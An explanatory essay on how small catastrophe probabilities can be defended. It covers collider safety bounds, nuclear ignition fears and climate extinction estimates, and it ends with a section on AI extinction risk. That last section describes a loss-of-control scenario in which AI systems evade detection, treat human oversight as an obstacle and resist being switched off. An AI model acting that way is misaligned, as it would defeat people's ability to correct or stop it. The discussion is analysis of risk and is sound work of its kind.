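To estimate how often people make calculation errors, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to calculate correctly. Studies suggest that patients receive the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

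Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Fallout hit parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. For a bad theory, they cite the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years.

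Retractions give a rough idea of how often published papers are seriously flawed. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

None of this evidence measures very well how often such arguments fail. A rounding error rarely reverses a paper's conclusion, and biomedical research is a poor guide to physics. The predicted yield of Castle Bravo was wrong by a factor of two to four, and an error of that size would make no difference to an estimate of 10^-18. But the evidence doesn't have to be precise, because in the example above an argument for 10^-18 needs a failure rate of around one in a trillion, and nothing in the record suggests that scientists come anywhere near that.

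### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists have published upper bounds below 10^-18 on the risk of one particular catastrophe. They were responding to fears about two machines that accelerate particles to almost the speed of light and smash them together: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva.

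Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three ways a particle collision might destroy the Earth. It might create a tiny black hole that swallows the planet. If empty space isn't already in its lowest energy state, the collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything. Or the collision might produce a *strangelet*, a lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei don't contain. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until nothing else was left of the planet.

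The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have produced similar collisions for billions of years. If N natural collisions have done no harm, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N, so a machine that makes n of them carries a risk of at most about n/N. Jaffe and colleagues expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei. About 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened in the observable universe, which gives a bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC destroys empty space. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only collisions between nuclei that heavy raises the bound to 2 × 10^-26.

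Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) did a similar count for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10^31 on all the visible stars. By the n/N rule, the Earth's survival limits the risk only to about 1 in 100,000, and the Sun's to about 1 in a billion. Including the rest of the Milky Way brings the bound below 10^-18.

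Cosmic rays are an imperfect test of a collider's safety because they hit targets that are nearly at rest, so whatever they create tends to keep moving at high speed. A small black hole made this way might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head on, so what they create can move slowly, and a black hole made there might stay in the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues answer this with a series of arguments that draw on an analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. According to standard theory, the LHC can't make black holes, and any it did make would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. If they somehow lasted, most would carry an electric charge, and charged ones from cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. Stable, neutral black holes might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them.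 If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If they grew slowly, the Earth would still last for billions of years. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails.

The design came after earlier arguments had run into problems. Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed black holes at RHIC by calculating that gravity in its collisions was about 10^-22 of the strength required. New theories with extra dimensions then made much stronger gravity conceivable at the LHC. In 2003 a CERN group relied instead on Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accept but had never observed, and the argument from dense stars followed in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that physicists kept replacing their reasons as new theory undermined the old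 ones, but adds that this doesn't show the LHC is dangerous. Four of the five 2008 reviewers worked at CERN, which, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes, never presented them as independent.

A less obvious problem is that nobody could survive a collapse of empty space to observe it, so observers will always find that their own part of the universe has survived, whether such disasters are impossible or common. The physicists' bounds did not account for this until 2005, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the gap, five years after RHIC started running. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^-12 per year. That is reassuring, but it is a million times larger than 10^-18, and one of the best candidates for a published bound below 10^-18 had relied on the oversight.

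### Kent's objection

The bounds for strangelets were much weaker. Jaffe and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets formed in space would end up in new stars and blow them apart. Both bounds depended heavily on assumptions about how strangelets behave.

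The physicist Adrian Kent thought they had badly misjudged what these results meant. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table applies his method to ten years of running RHIC.

| Feared event | Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of empty space, iron collisions | Survival of the visible universe | 2 × 10^-36 | 10^-26 |
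| Collapse of empty space, gold collisions | Survival of the visible universe | 2 × 10^-26 | 10^-16 |
| Strangelet, least cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Strangelet, most cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Strangelet, rapid destruction | Rate of exploding stars | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Strangelet, destruction over a billion years | Rate of exploding stars | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |

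In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues bounded the risk at 1 in 10,000 for the most cautious case and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed that remark, tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues had claimed that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound of 2 × 10^-9 per year couldn't support that claim, because it allows a better than even chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

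No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and Kent argues that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rujula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a handful of people. A similar standard for the whole population would require a risk well below 10^-15 per year. Including future generations, which he estimated at about 10^17 lives, lowers the limit to 10^-22. A risk of 10^-18 per year would therefore be acceptable only if future generations were left out.

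Kent stresses that a bound is only an upper limit and that the true risk could be zero. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets were impossible, and Jaffe and colleagues considered those reasons sufficient even without the evidence from the Moon. Kent set those reasons aside and argued, correctly, that the bounds weren't good enough on their own. His stricter limits on acceptable risk are more debatable because they leave out the experiments' possible benefits, and he concedes that a small chance of a very useful discovery could offset a small chance of disaster.

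The bound of 2 × 10^-8 also depends on about 30 steps of reasoning. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. In an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, Ord complained about people who quoted the same figure, 1 in 50 million, to reassure the public about the LHC.

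### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists checked for the first time whether an experiment might end the world. Some who were working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied the problem and, using well-established physics, found that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction.

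They didn't give a probability. The figure people remember comes from a 1959 published interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. He reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculations gave slightly less. Kent couldn't see how any calculation could have produced such a number, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe thought no meaningful probability existed, because there was no plausible way to reach the conditions the reaction needed.

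Compton's number is a reason to be wary of small probabilities in general. It sounds like a measurement, and he apparently used it to decide what risk was acceptable, but nobody had calculated it. A figure of 10^-18 would have been just as baseless, even though it was nearer the truth.

Konopinski and his colleagues were less confident than Bethe. Their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support (quoted in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). The first test went ahead in July 1945 anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. But nine years later, the designers of Castle Bravo, who were experts at the same laboratory and understood the theory, made the kind of mistake Konopinski's group had worried about when they left out a reaction that mattered.

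### One-in-a-billion confidence about AI

Physicists could at least use cosmic rays as evidence. Alexander argued in 2015 that people claim similar confidence about AI with much less evidence. An online calculator asked users for the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century, and the lowest answer it accepted was 0.01%. People complained that they wanted to enter numbers like one in a million or one in a billion.

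He pointed out that people are badly overconfident. In experiments with true-or-false questions, those who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claim only a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. To justify claiming a one-in-a-million chance of error, a person should be able to make a million similar predictions about future technology and get only one wrong. At 25 predictions a page, that would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. By the same calculation, a one-in-a-billion chance of error would take 27,000 books, and a 10^-18 chance would take 27 trillion, or about 3,000 for every person alive.

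Experts have a poor record on predictions of this kind. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it.

Trivia questions are a weak guide to how well people do when they think carefully about one subject. The argument from a million predictions is better because it doesn't depend on the trivia experiments. Nobody has anything like the record of long-range forecasts that one-in-a-billion confidence would require. This is a reason not to dismiss the danger, but it is little help in estimating its size, since risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 are both compatible with it. The argument also applies only to the baseline risk, not to one donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe.

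Someone who objects to the whole style of argument for reducing existential risk can't escape it by putting the probability for AI at 10^-66, because the argument also applies to asteroids. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander notes that we can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, and that it is vastly higher than 10^-66. Kent gives about 10^-8 for an asteroid 10 kilometres across.

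### Most invented catastrophes are extremely improbable

Even so, a probability as small as 10^-18 is sometimes justified. Suppose someone writes down a random-looking sequence of 60 heads and tails, then tosses a coin 60 times. The chance of getting exactly that sequence is about 10^-18, just as it was for 60 heads. The possibility of a trick coin hardly matters here, because a two-headed coin makes 60 heads certain but no known defect favours the written sequence. There are about 10^18 possible sequences, only one can happen, and their probabilities must sum to 1, so a typical sequence has a probability of about 10^-18 whether or not the coin is fair.

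The same reasoning applies to catastrophes that people make up. Suppose a stranger says that a buried machine will destroy the Earth if anyone types a certain 18-digit code. There are 10^18 such codes, so even if we were certain that the machine existed, we should give any particular code a 10^-18 chance of being right, unless we had some reason to favour it. The machine almost certainly doesn't exist, so the chance should be much lower.

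If hypotheses exclude each other, no more than a thousand of them can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. People can invent rival wizards, gods and doomsday machines without limit, so most of these inventions must have minute probabilities, and it isn't arrogant to reject one of them with extreme confidence. Alexander accepts this and thinks that estimates as low as 10^-20 can be reasonable when there are a great many mutually exclusive possibilities. In his example of a lottery, even if the draw is rigged, there is no reason to think that it is rigged in favour of one particular player, Bob.

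But this works only for specific, arbitrary hypotheses. "The LHC destroys the Earth" covers every way in which that could happen, so we can't treat it as one of 10^18 equally likely possibilities. If we split a 1% risk into 10^16 equally likely, detailed scenarios, each has a probability of 10^-18, but the total risk is still 1%.

It is also easy to miscount the possibilities. Alexander found a creationist who had calculated that the parts of a living cell had a 1 in 10^4,478,296 chance of coming together at random, and concluded that God must have made the cell. The arithmetic may well be correct, but nobody thinks that the first cell assembled itself in one step by pure chance, so the number has no bearing on whether life evolved.

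### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely. Jaffe and colleagues point out that someone can get around their Moon-based bound by supposing that strangelets behave in just the right way to leave the Moon intact, but that this gives no reason to think RHIC will produce dangerous ones. Dar and colleagues consider the possibility that strange matter is stable only in lumps smaller than the Earth, so that every star contains a small strange core that astronomers can't detect. Dar and colleagues can't disprove this, but it requires such a precise coincidence that it is extremely improbable.

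In the formula, this is a claim about P(X|not A), and much of the disagreement is about that term. Ord and colleagues consider how low it must be for the LHC to be acceptable. If we tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

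That seems too pessimistic. When a safety argument fails, we should go back to what we believed before we heard it, and few physicists would have started out with a 1 in 700 chance that a new collider would destroy the Earth. The history of the black hole arguments also supports a lower figure, since each time physicists found a problem with one, they found another that led to the same conclusion. But to reach a total of 10^-18 with the same chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be 10^-14. Nobody has a good reason to assume a chance that low for a machine that creates new conditions.

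Ord and colleagues also discuss the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer, as Greaves does about helping a stranger across the road, that without a plausible way for the pencil to do this, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. Even ordinary actions may carry risks of around 10^-18. Häggström suggests that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Billions of people who each cross a few streets a day make about 10^15 crossings in a century. If one of those crossings sets off a world war, and one world war in a thousand ends in existential catastrophe, then each crossing carries a risk of about 10^-18, though these inputs are guesses.

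### When is 10^-18 a defensible estimate?

We can reasonably assign a probability of 10^-18 to an arbitrary story that has no evidence in its favour and a vast number of equally plausible rivals, and even that may be far too high. We don't need to know much about the world to make this estimate, so there are fewer ways for it to be wrong.

If there is a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen, a probability of 10^-18 needs very strong physical or statistical evidence. The same event must have occurred naturally more than 10^18 times as often as we plan to cause it, under conditions that are similar in every way that matters, and someone must have been in a position to notice a disaster. Since even that argument could contain a mistake, there should be others that wouldn't fail for the same reason, or strong grounds for thinking the disaster very unlikely even if the argument is wrong.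 The evidence from stars puts the LHC closer to this standard than almost anything else people have worried about.

The Earth's history can't show that a risk is as small as 10^-18. If something has never happened in 4.5 billion years, its probability is likely to be below about one in a billion per year, but the record can't show that it is much lower. Even that limit may be too optimistic for the worst disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, show that events that would have prevented us from existing look rarer in the historical record than they are.

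Neither a single calculation nor a feeling that the risk is ridiculous is enough to show that it is as small as 10^-18. That figure is hardest to defend for new technologies and large changes to the planet, because their effects depend on how people respond and there are no natural trials to count. We know of only one industrial civilisation. It has burned fossil fuels on a large scale for about 250 years and built computers for about 80, and surviving that long doesn't rule out even a 1 in 1,000 risk per year.

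## How likely is climate change to end humanity, and by what pathways?

Researchers estimate the existential risk from climate change by tracing how warming might lead to catastrophe and judging each step. The most detailed attempt is Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023), a report of several hundred pages that he wrote as research for a book by MacAskill. He puts the chance that climate change directly drives humanity extinct at about 1 in 3 million. He thinks it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading indirectly to an existential catastrophe, mainly through war. Some of his critics think these numbers are far too low, and others think nobody can give a number at all.

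### How hot could it get?

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that warming this century will reach about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country keeps its pledges. The projection for current policies was 3.1°C a year earlier, but UNEP attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and expects the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

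The risk of extinction depends on the chance of much greater warming. That chance depends on how much carbon people burn and on *climate sensitivity*, the warming that follows when the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubles. For about 40 years the usual estimate of sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, now considers 2.5 to 4°C likely and 2 to 5°C very likely. Partly because of this narrower range, Halstead puts the chance of 4°C of warming on current policies at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. Earlier estimates of the chance of 6°C were above 10%.

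Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, is less reassured. He cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that 700 parts per million (ppm) of CO2 would bring about a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming. That concentration is about 1.3 doublings of the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, so 6°C of warming would require a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C per doubling of CO2. Kemp acknowledges that the IPCC's narrower sensitivity range makes this less likely. But he adds that emissions had until then followed the worst standard scenario most closely, and that one study of economic growth found a more than 35% chance of emissions exceeding that scenario.

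Halstead thinks cheap clean energy has made that scenario obsolete. Between 2010 and 2020 the cost of solar power fell by 15% a year, while none of nearly 3,000 model runs had projected an annual fall of more than 6%. UNEP's 2.8°C is also close to the 2.7°C he considered most likely in 2022. However, he expected governments to strengthen their policies, and three years later the projection was no lower.

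### Could warming feed on itself?

The most direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming boils away the oceans and leaves the Earth like Venus. According to Halstead, models suggest this would take at least 3,000 ppm of CO2. People could recover at most about 3 trillion tonnes of carbon from the ground. One ppm corresponds to about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon, so burning all 3 trillion tonnes would add roughly 1,400 ppm to the present level of more than 400, even if the oceans and forests absorbed nothing. The Earth has also been at least 17°C hotter several times without losing its oceans. Kemp agrees that a runaway is highly unlikely, though he notes that some simple models don't rule it out.

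The loss of low clouds, which reflect sunlight, is a more serious worry. Some modelling suggests that they would break up at about 1,200 ppm of CO2, adding 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already happened. Nobody has studied what 13°C would do to human societies, but Halstead finds it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die. Kemp thinks CO2 could approach the threshold by the end of the century, but Halstead finds it hard to describe a plausible future in which it does. If the real threshold is much lower than the modelled one, lower emissions offer less protection than Halstead assumes.

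Other parts of the climate system also have *tipping points*, levels of warming beyond which a change sustains itself. Kemp cites an assessment that 6 of 16 such changes become likely at 1.5 to 2°C. Scientists led by the University of Exeter concluded in the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing theirs. These changes could do enormous damage without adding much to global warming:

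- If the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards collapsed, the monsoons in India and West Africa would probably weaken. Models put the chance of this at 1 to 5% with 4°C of warming, and Halstead thinks they understate it.
- If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the sea could rise about 5 metres in a century and flood many large cities.
- Thawing permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, would release carbon and add perhaps 0.1°C, at the high end of Halstead's estimates.

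One reader checked Halstead's reassuring figure of 1 trillion tonnes for the carbon in permafrost and found that it covered only the top three metres of soil. Including deeper soil brings the total to between 1.7 and 2 trillion tonnes. The larger total doesn't by itself mean more warming, because that depends on how much permafrost thaws and how quickly.

### Crops, ecosystems and heat

Famine could kill everyone only if harvests failed almost everywhere for years. Heat and drought reduce yields and make farm work harder, but yields have still grown for decades, and calories per person have risen by 20 to 50% in almost every region since 1961. Extra CO2 also helps plants grow. Halstead expects the world to produce more food at 4°C of warming than it does today, and he thinks agriculture could survive even 9.5°C.

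A large famine is much easier to imagine than a universal one. Several major crops could fail in the same year, and the jump in prices would hit countries too poor to import food. A commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that famines might kill up to 600 million people over several decades. Halstead admits that his forecast assumes farming will keep improving. People trying to rebuild after a nuclear war would have to feed themselves in a hotter climate without those improvements.

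The ecosystem pathway has more steps. Warming, hunting, pollution and habitat loss wipe out species, ecosystems collapse as a result, and agriculture collapses with them. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, which a blogger posted on LessWrong in June 2025, argues against each step. Scientists have recorded about 900 extinctions since 1500. At the rate since 1980, a mass extinction would take about 18,000 years, though this figure is too optimistic because some species are already endangered. If all pollinating insects vanished, crop production would fall by about 5% in richer countries and 8% in poorer ones. England destroyed most of its wild ecosystems over a thousand years while its harvests grew enormously.

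Kemp, by contrast, thinks warming probably played a central role in all five great mass extinctions, and he cites a 2021 analysis that puts the threshold for another at about 5.2°C. Halstead replies that warm periods haven't caused ecological disaster since the Cretaceous began 145 million years ago, perhaps because the continents had moved apart by then. In one of those periods, the Earth warmed by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Even at its fastest, that is less than 0.2°C per century, roughly a tenth of the present rate, so it is weak evidence that species can cope with warming now.

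The last step, from mass extinction to human extinction, is the weakest, whichever of them is right about the past. A mass extinction is a loss of most species, but humans are unusually hard to kill off because they live in almost every climate and grow their own food. Heat could make parts of the tropics dangerous to work in, but it would leave cooler regions habitable, so it also fails as a route to extinction.

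### War and cascading disasters

Kemp complains that Ord and MacAskill answered an easier question than the one they asked. Ord considered whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill considered whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. People could still destroy each other even if the planet could feed them.

The most plausible chain runs from failed harvests to civil war, then to war between states, and then to war between major powers. There is some evidence for the first link, especially in poor countries with weak governments, but researchers agree that climate has so far mattered much less than poverty or the quality of the state. In one review, 62% of studies found that climate change raises the risk of conflict, usually by a small amount. There is also some evidence that countries in civil war get into more military disputes with their neighbours.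 The last link is the weakest, since it is hard to see how failed harvests in the tropics would make the United States fight Russia or China. India and Pakistan are more worrying because both have nuclear weapons and many farmers.

Historical collapses suggest that the effect of a climate shock depends on the society it hits. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown during one, but the other coincided with a lasting crisis, apparently because the city was by then suffering from warfare and inequality.

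Kemp therefore thinks it a mistake to ask whether climate change alone could kill everyone, and he describes how several disasters might combine. In his scenario, the world has warmed by 4°C by 2075, and NATO sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, so the survivors of the nuclear winter face 4.5°C of warming within decades. A modified smallpox virus has also escaped from a laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild the industries they need, and the last human dies in New Zealand.

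A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true, but many other sequences could end the same way, and the risk is the combined probability of all of them. A study of warming alone would miss factors like the spraying, which makes the typical outcome milder and the worst outcome more severe.

It is also hard to say which disaster caused the extinction in Kemp's story. A reasonable approach is to compare the total risk of existential catastrophe with and without climate change, and attribute the difference to climate change. A nuclear war would then count toward the risk from climate change only if it would not have happened in a cooler world.

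### How Halstead gets his numbers

For direct extinction, Halstead multiplies two probabilities. His rough model gives a 1 in 500,000 chance that people will ever burn all the recoverable fossil fuels. If they do, there is a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.6°C of warming. The product is

1/500,000 × 1/6 = 1/3,000,000

This estimate is cautious in one respect, since it treats any warming above 9.6°C as fatal to everyone, which Halstead doesn't believe. It is much less cautious about the first number, which is a forecast of energy use over all future time. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that forecast is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning everything in that case, the risk rises to about 1 in 500,000, six times higher. Halstead built several such models and says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000. That figure is easier to defend than 1 in 3 million.

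The indirect estimate comes from a model of great-power war. A simple example with invented numbers assumes that 1 in 100 such wars ends in existential catastrophe. If climate change raises the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, the risk is 1 in 100,000. If it raises the chance by 10 percentage points, the risk is 1 in 1,000, about the highest figure Halstead can reach. He warns that many of the inputs are hard to quantify because there is "essentially no literature on them".

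In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than Halstead's best guess. The two estimates aren't independent, since Ord relied partly on Halstead's unpublished research, as the philosopher Émile Torres notes in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists 2022). The careers charity 80,000 Hours guessed in its *Climate change problem profile* that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks. For comparison, Halstead cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that imply a 0.7% chance of synthetic biology killing more than 95% of people by 2100.

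### Can anyone defend a figure below 0.1%?

Readers of the LessWrong summary argued about this in 2025. One was confident that the existential risk is no greater than 1%, because otherwise climate models would show a noticeable chance of extinction. But he wouldn't put it below 0.1%, since their assumptions may fail in extreme conditions. He found it hard to justify Halstead's implied view that runaway warming has less than a 0.001% chance.

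Another reader replied that extinction would require warming to wipe out every human group on Earth, and that even 10,000 survivors in a few enclaves might eventually rebuild. He also thought that within about a century technology would free people from depending on the climate. Even so, he put the total risk of extinction at 0.01 to 0.1%, well above Halstead's estimate. Most of that risk came from the possibility that scientists are wrong about methane trapped in ice under the sea, and that a sudden release could cause centuries' worth of warming at once. In the end, the two mostly disagreed about whether a 0.01% risk should be called existential.

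A third reader criticised Halstead's use of sources, saying that several papers cited in the summary were outdated or widely considered wrong, and that studies of climate impacts almost never examine the worst cases. A lack of agreement that extreme impacts are likely doesn't mean researchers agree they are unlikely. The comment doesn't name the papers, which weakens it. According to the summary, nineteen experts reviewed the report, but this doesn't mean that they all endorsed its conclusions.

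Kemp has evidence for the complaint about worst cases. Fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports refer to 3°C or more, yet over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a *Nature* survey expected at least that much by 2100. In a 2022 paper, *Climate Endgame*, he and his colleagues called for research on mass deaths, fragile societies and how disasters combine. Halstead answers that many studies now cover warming of up to 4.4°C, and that greater warming has become very unlikely.

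An estimate below 0.1% seems defensible for the risk that climate change directly causes human extinction. If the chance of 6°C of warming is 0.5%, that much warming would need a 1 in 5 chance of killing everyone for the total to reach 0.1%, and none of the pathways comes close to justifying that. The case for such a low estimate is weaker for indirect risk, which depends on how governments will behave in unprecedented crises. Kemp thinks precise figures for indirect risk are baseless, since even the best forecasters can't predict geopolitical events much more than a year ahead. That is a good reason to distrust the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible, and Kemp doesn't think it is.

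| Estimate | Probability | Times larger than 10^-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, direct extinction, all time | 1 in 3 million | 330 billion |
| Halstead, indirect risk, best guess | 1 in 100,000 | 10 trillion |
| LessWrong reader, extinction, lower figure | 1 in 10,000 | 100 trillion |
| Ord, existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 quadrillion |
| 80,000 Hours, contribution to other risks, at most | 1 in 1,000 | 1 quadrillion |

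Even the lowest estimate is 330 billion times larger than 10^-18. Closing that gap would require another safeguard against extinction that fails less than once in 330 billion cases, and nobody has proposed one.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes could dominate the calculation of how much society should spend on climate change, so the middle of the range may be a poor guide. We infer climate sensitivity from limited evidence, so we are unsure even how widely the possibilities spread. He showed that this kind of uncertainty produces a *fat tail*, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. He combined it with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption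 approaches zero.

As a simplified example, suppose the harm of living on a fraction x of today's consumption is 1/x, and the chance of falling below x is proportional to x. A collapse to a hundredth of today's consumption is then ten times worse than a collapse to a tenth, and ten times less likely, so each further tenfold collapse adds the same amount to the expected harm. These steps never end, so the total is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*.

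He didn't think anyone should spend an infinite amount. Some cap on the harm is necessary, and he argued that how much to spend then depends more on the cap and the shape of the tail, which nobody can measure well, than on the ordinary damage that economists usually estimate.

In reply, William Nordhaus argued in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's preferences. The assumed preferences imply that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing all their consumption, but real people accept such chances all the time. When Nordhaus tested extreme cases in his model of the climate and the economy, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, severe damage and bad policy all at once. Governments could also change course as they learned more. Weitzman answered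 that CO2 stays in the air for so long, and the climate responds so slowly, that governments might learn too late.

Nordhaus is right about the infinity, because nobody can live on a billionth of today's consumption. Beyond some point the outcome is extinction, so the calculation is again the value of humanity's future multiplied by the chance of losing it. But Weitzman's more modest claim still holds, that a policy designed for 2.7°C may be a bad one if there is a 5% chance of 4°C, because damage can grow much faster than temperature.

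### The harm that is likely

One study, which the LessWrong summary considers too pessimistic, implies up to about 5 million extra deaths a year from heat. The summary calls this a 1% increase in deaths, but it would be closer to 8%, since about 60 million people die each year. The blogger suggests that even a million extra deaths a year would make climate change a very important problem. The sea will probably rise by about 75 centimetres this century, forcing perhaps a few hundred thousand people a year to move, mostly in Asia. Over the next 10,000 years it will probably rise by about 10 metres.

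Models that add up the damage sector by sector suggest that 4°C of warming would cost the equivalent of about 5% of world GDP. Some statistical studies put the figure at around 25%, though Halstead distrusts their methods. Average incomes should still rise by several hundred percent by 2100, but the damage falls mainly on hot, poor countries that did the least to cause it, and Halstead thinks many of them may end up worse off than they are today. Burning fossil fuels also pollutes the air. Kemp cites an estimate that this caused about 10 million deaths in 2012, so cutting emissions would save lives even if the climate weren't changing.

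These harms are much larger than the existential risk if we count only people living this century. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8.2 billion people means 82,000 expected deaths, and heat that killed a million people a year would exceed that toll in about a month. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about eight years. The existential risk is larger only if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

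## How likely is AI to end humanity, and what do the estimates rest on?

Estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity range from about 0.4% to 10% in surveys and forecasting tournaments, higher than most estimates for climate change. But these figures rest on weaker evidence. For climate change, Halstead could start from measured emissions and decades of research. The AI systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about how such systems would behave.

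### How AI could end humanity

The most discussed danger is that people lose control of AI. In this scenario, companies build systems that are better than people at planning, hacking and science, the systems pursue goals that conflict with ours, and nobody detects this in time or stops them. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the example of a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and then alters the Earth's environment on a vast scale. Such changes could kill everyone even if that was not the system's goal.

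*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives several reasons to expect such a conflict even though people choose what AI is for. Companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests over long periods, and firms' interests already clash. Most goals are also easier to achieve with more electricity, computers and power, so a system with a harmless final goal may still compete with us for these things and resist being switched off. Developers usually correct a system by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they like, but this doesn't guarantee that it has learned the goal the developers intended.

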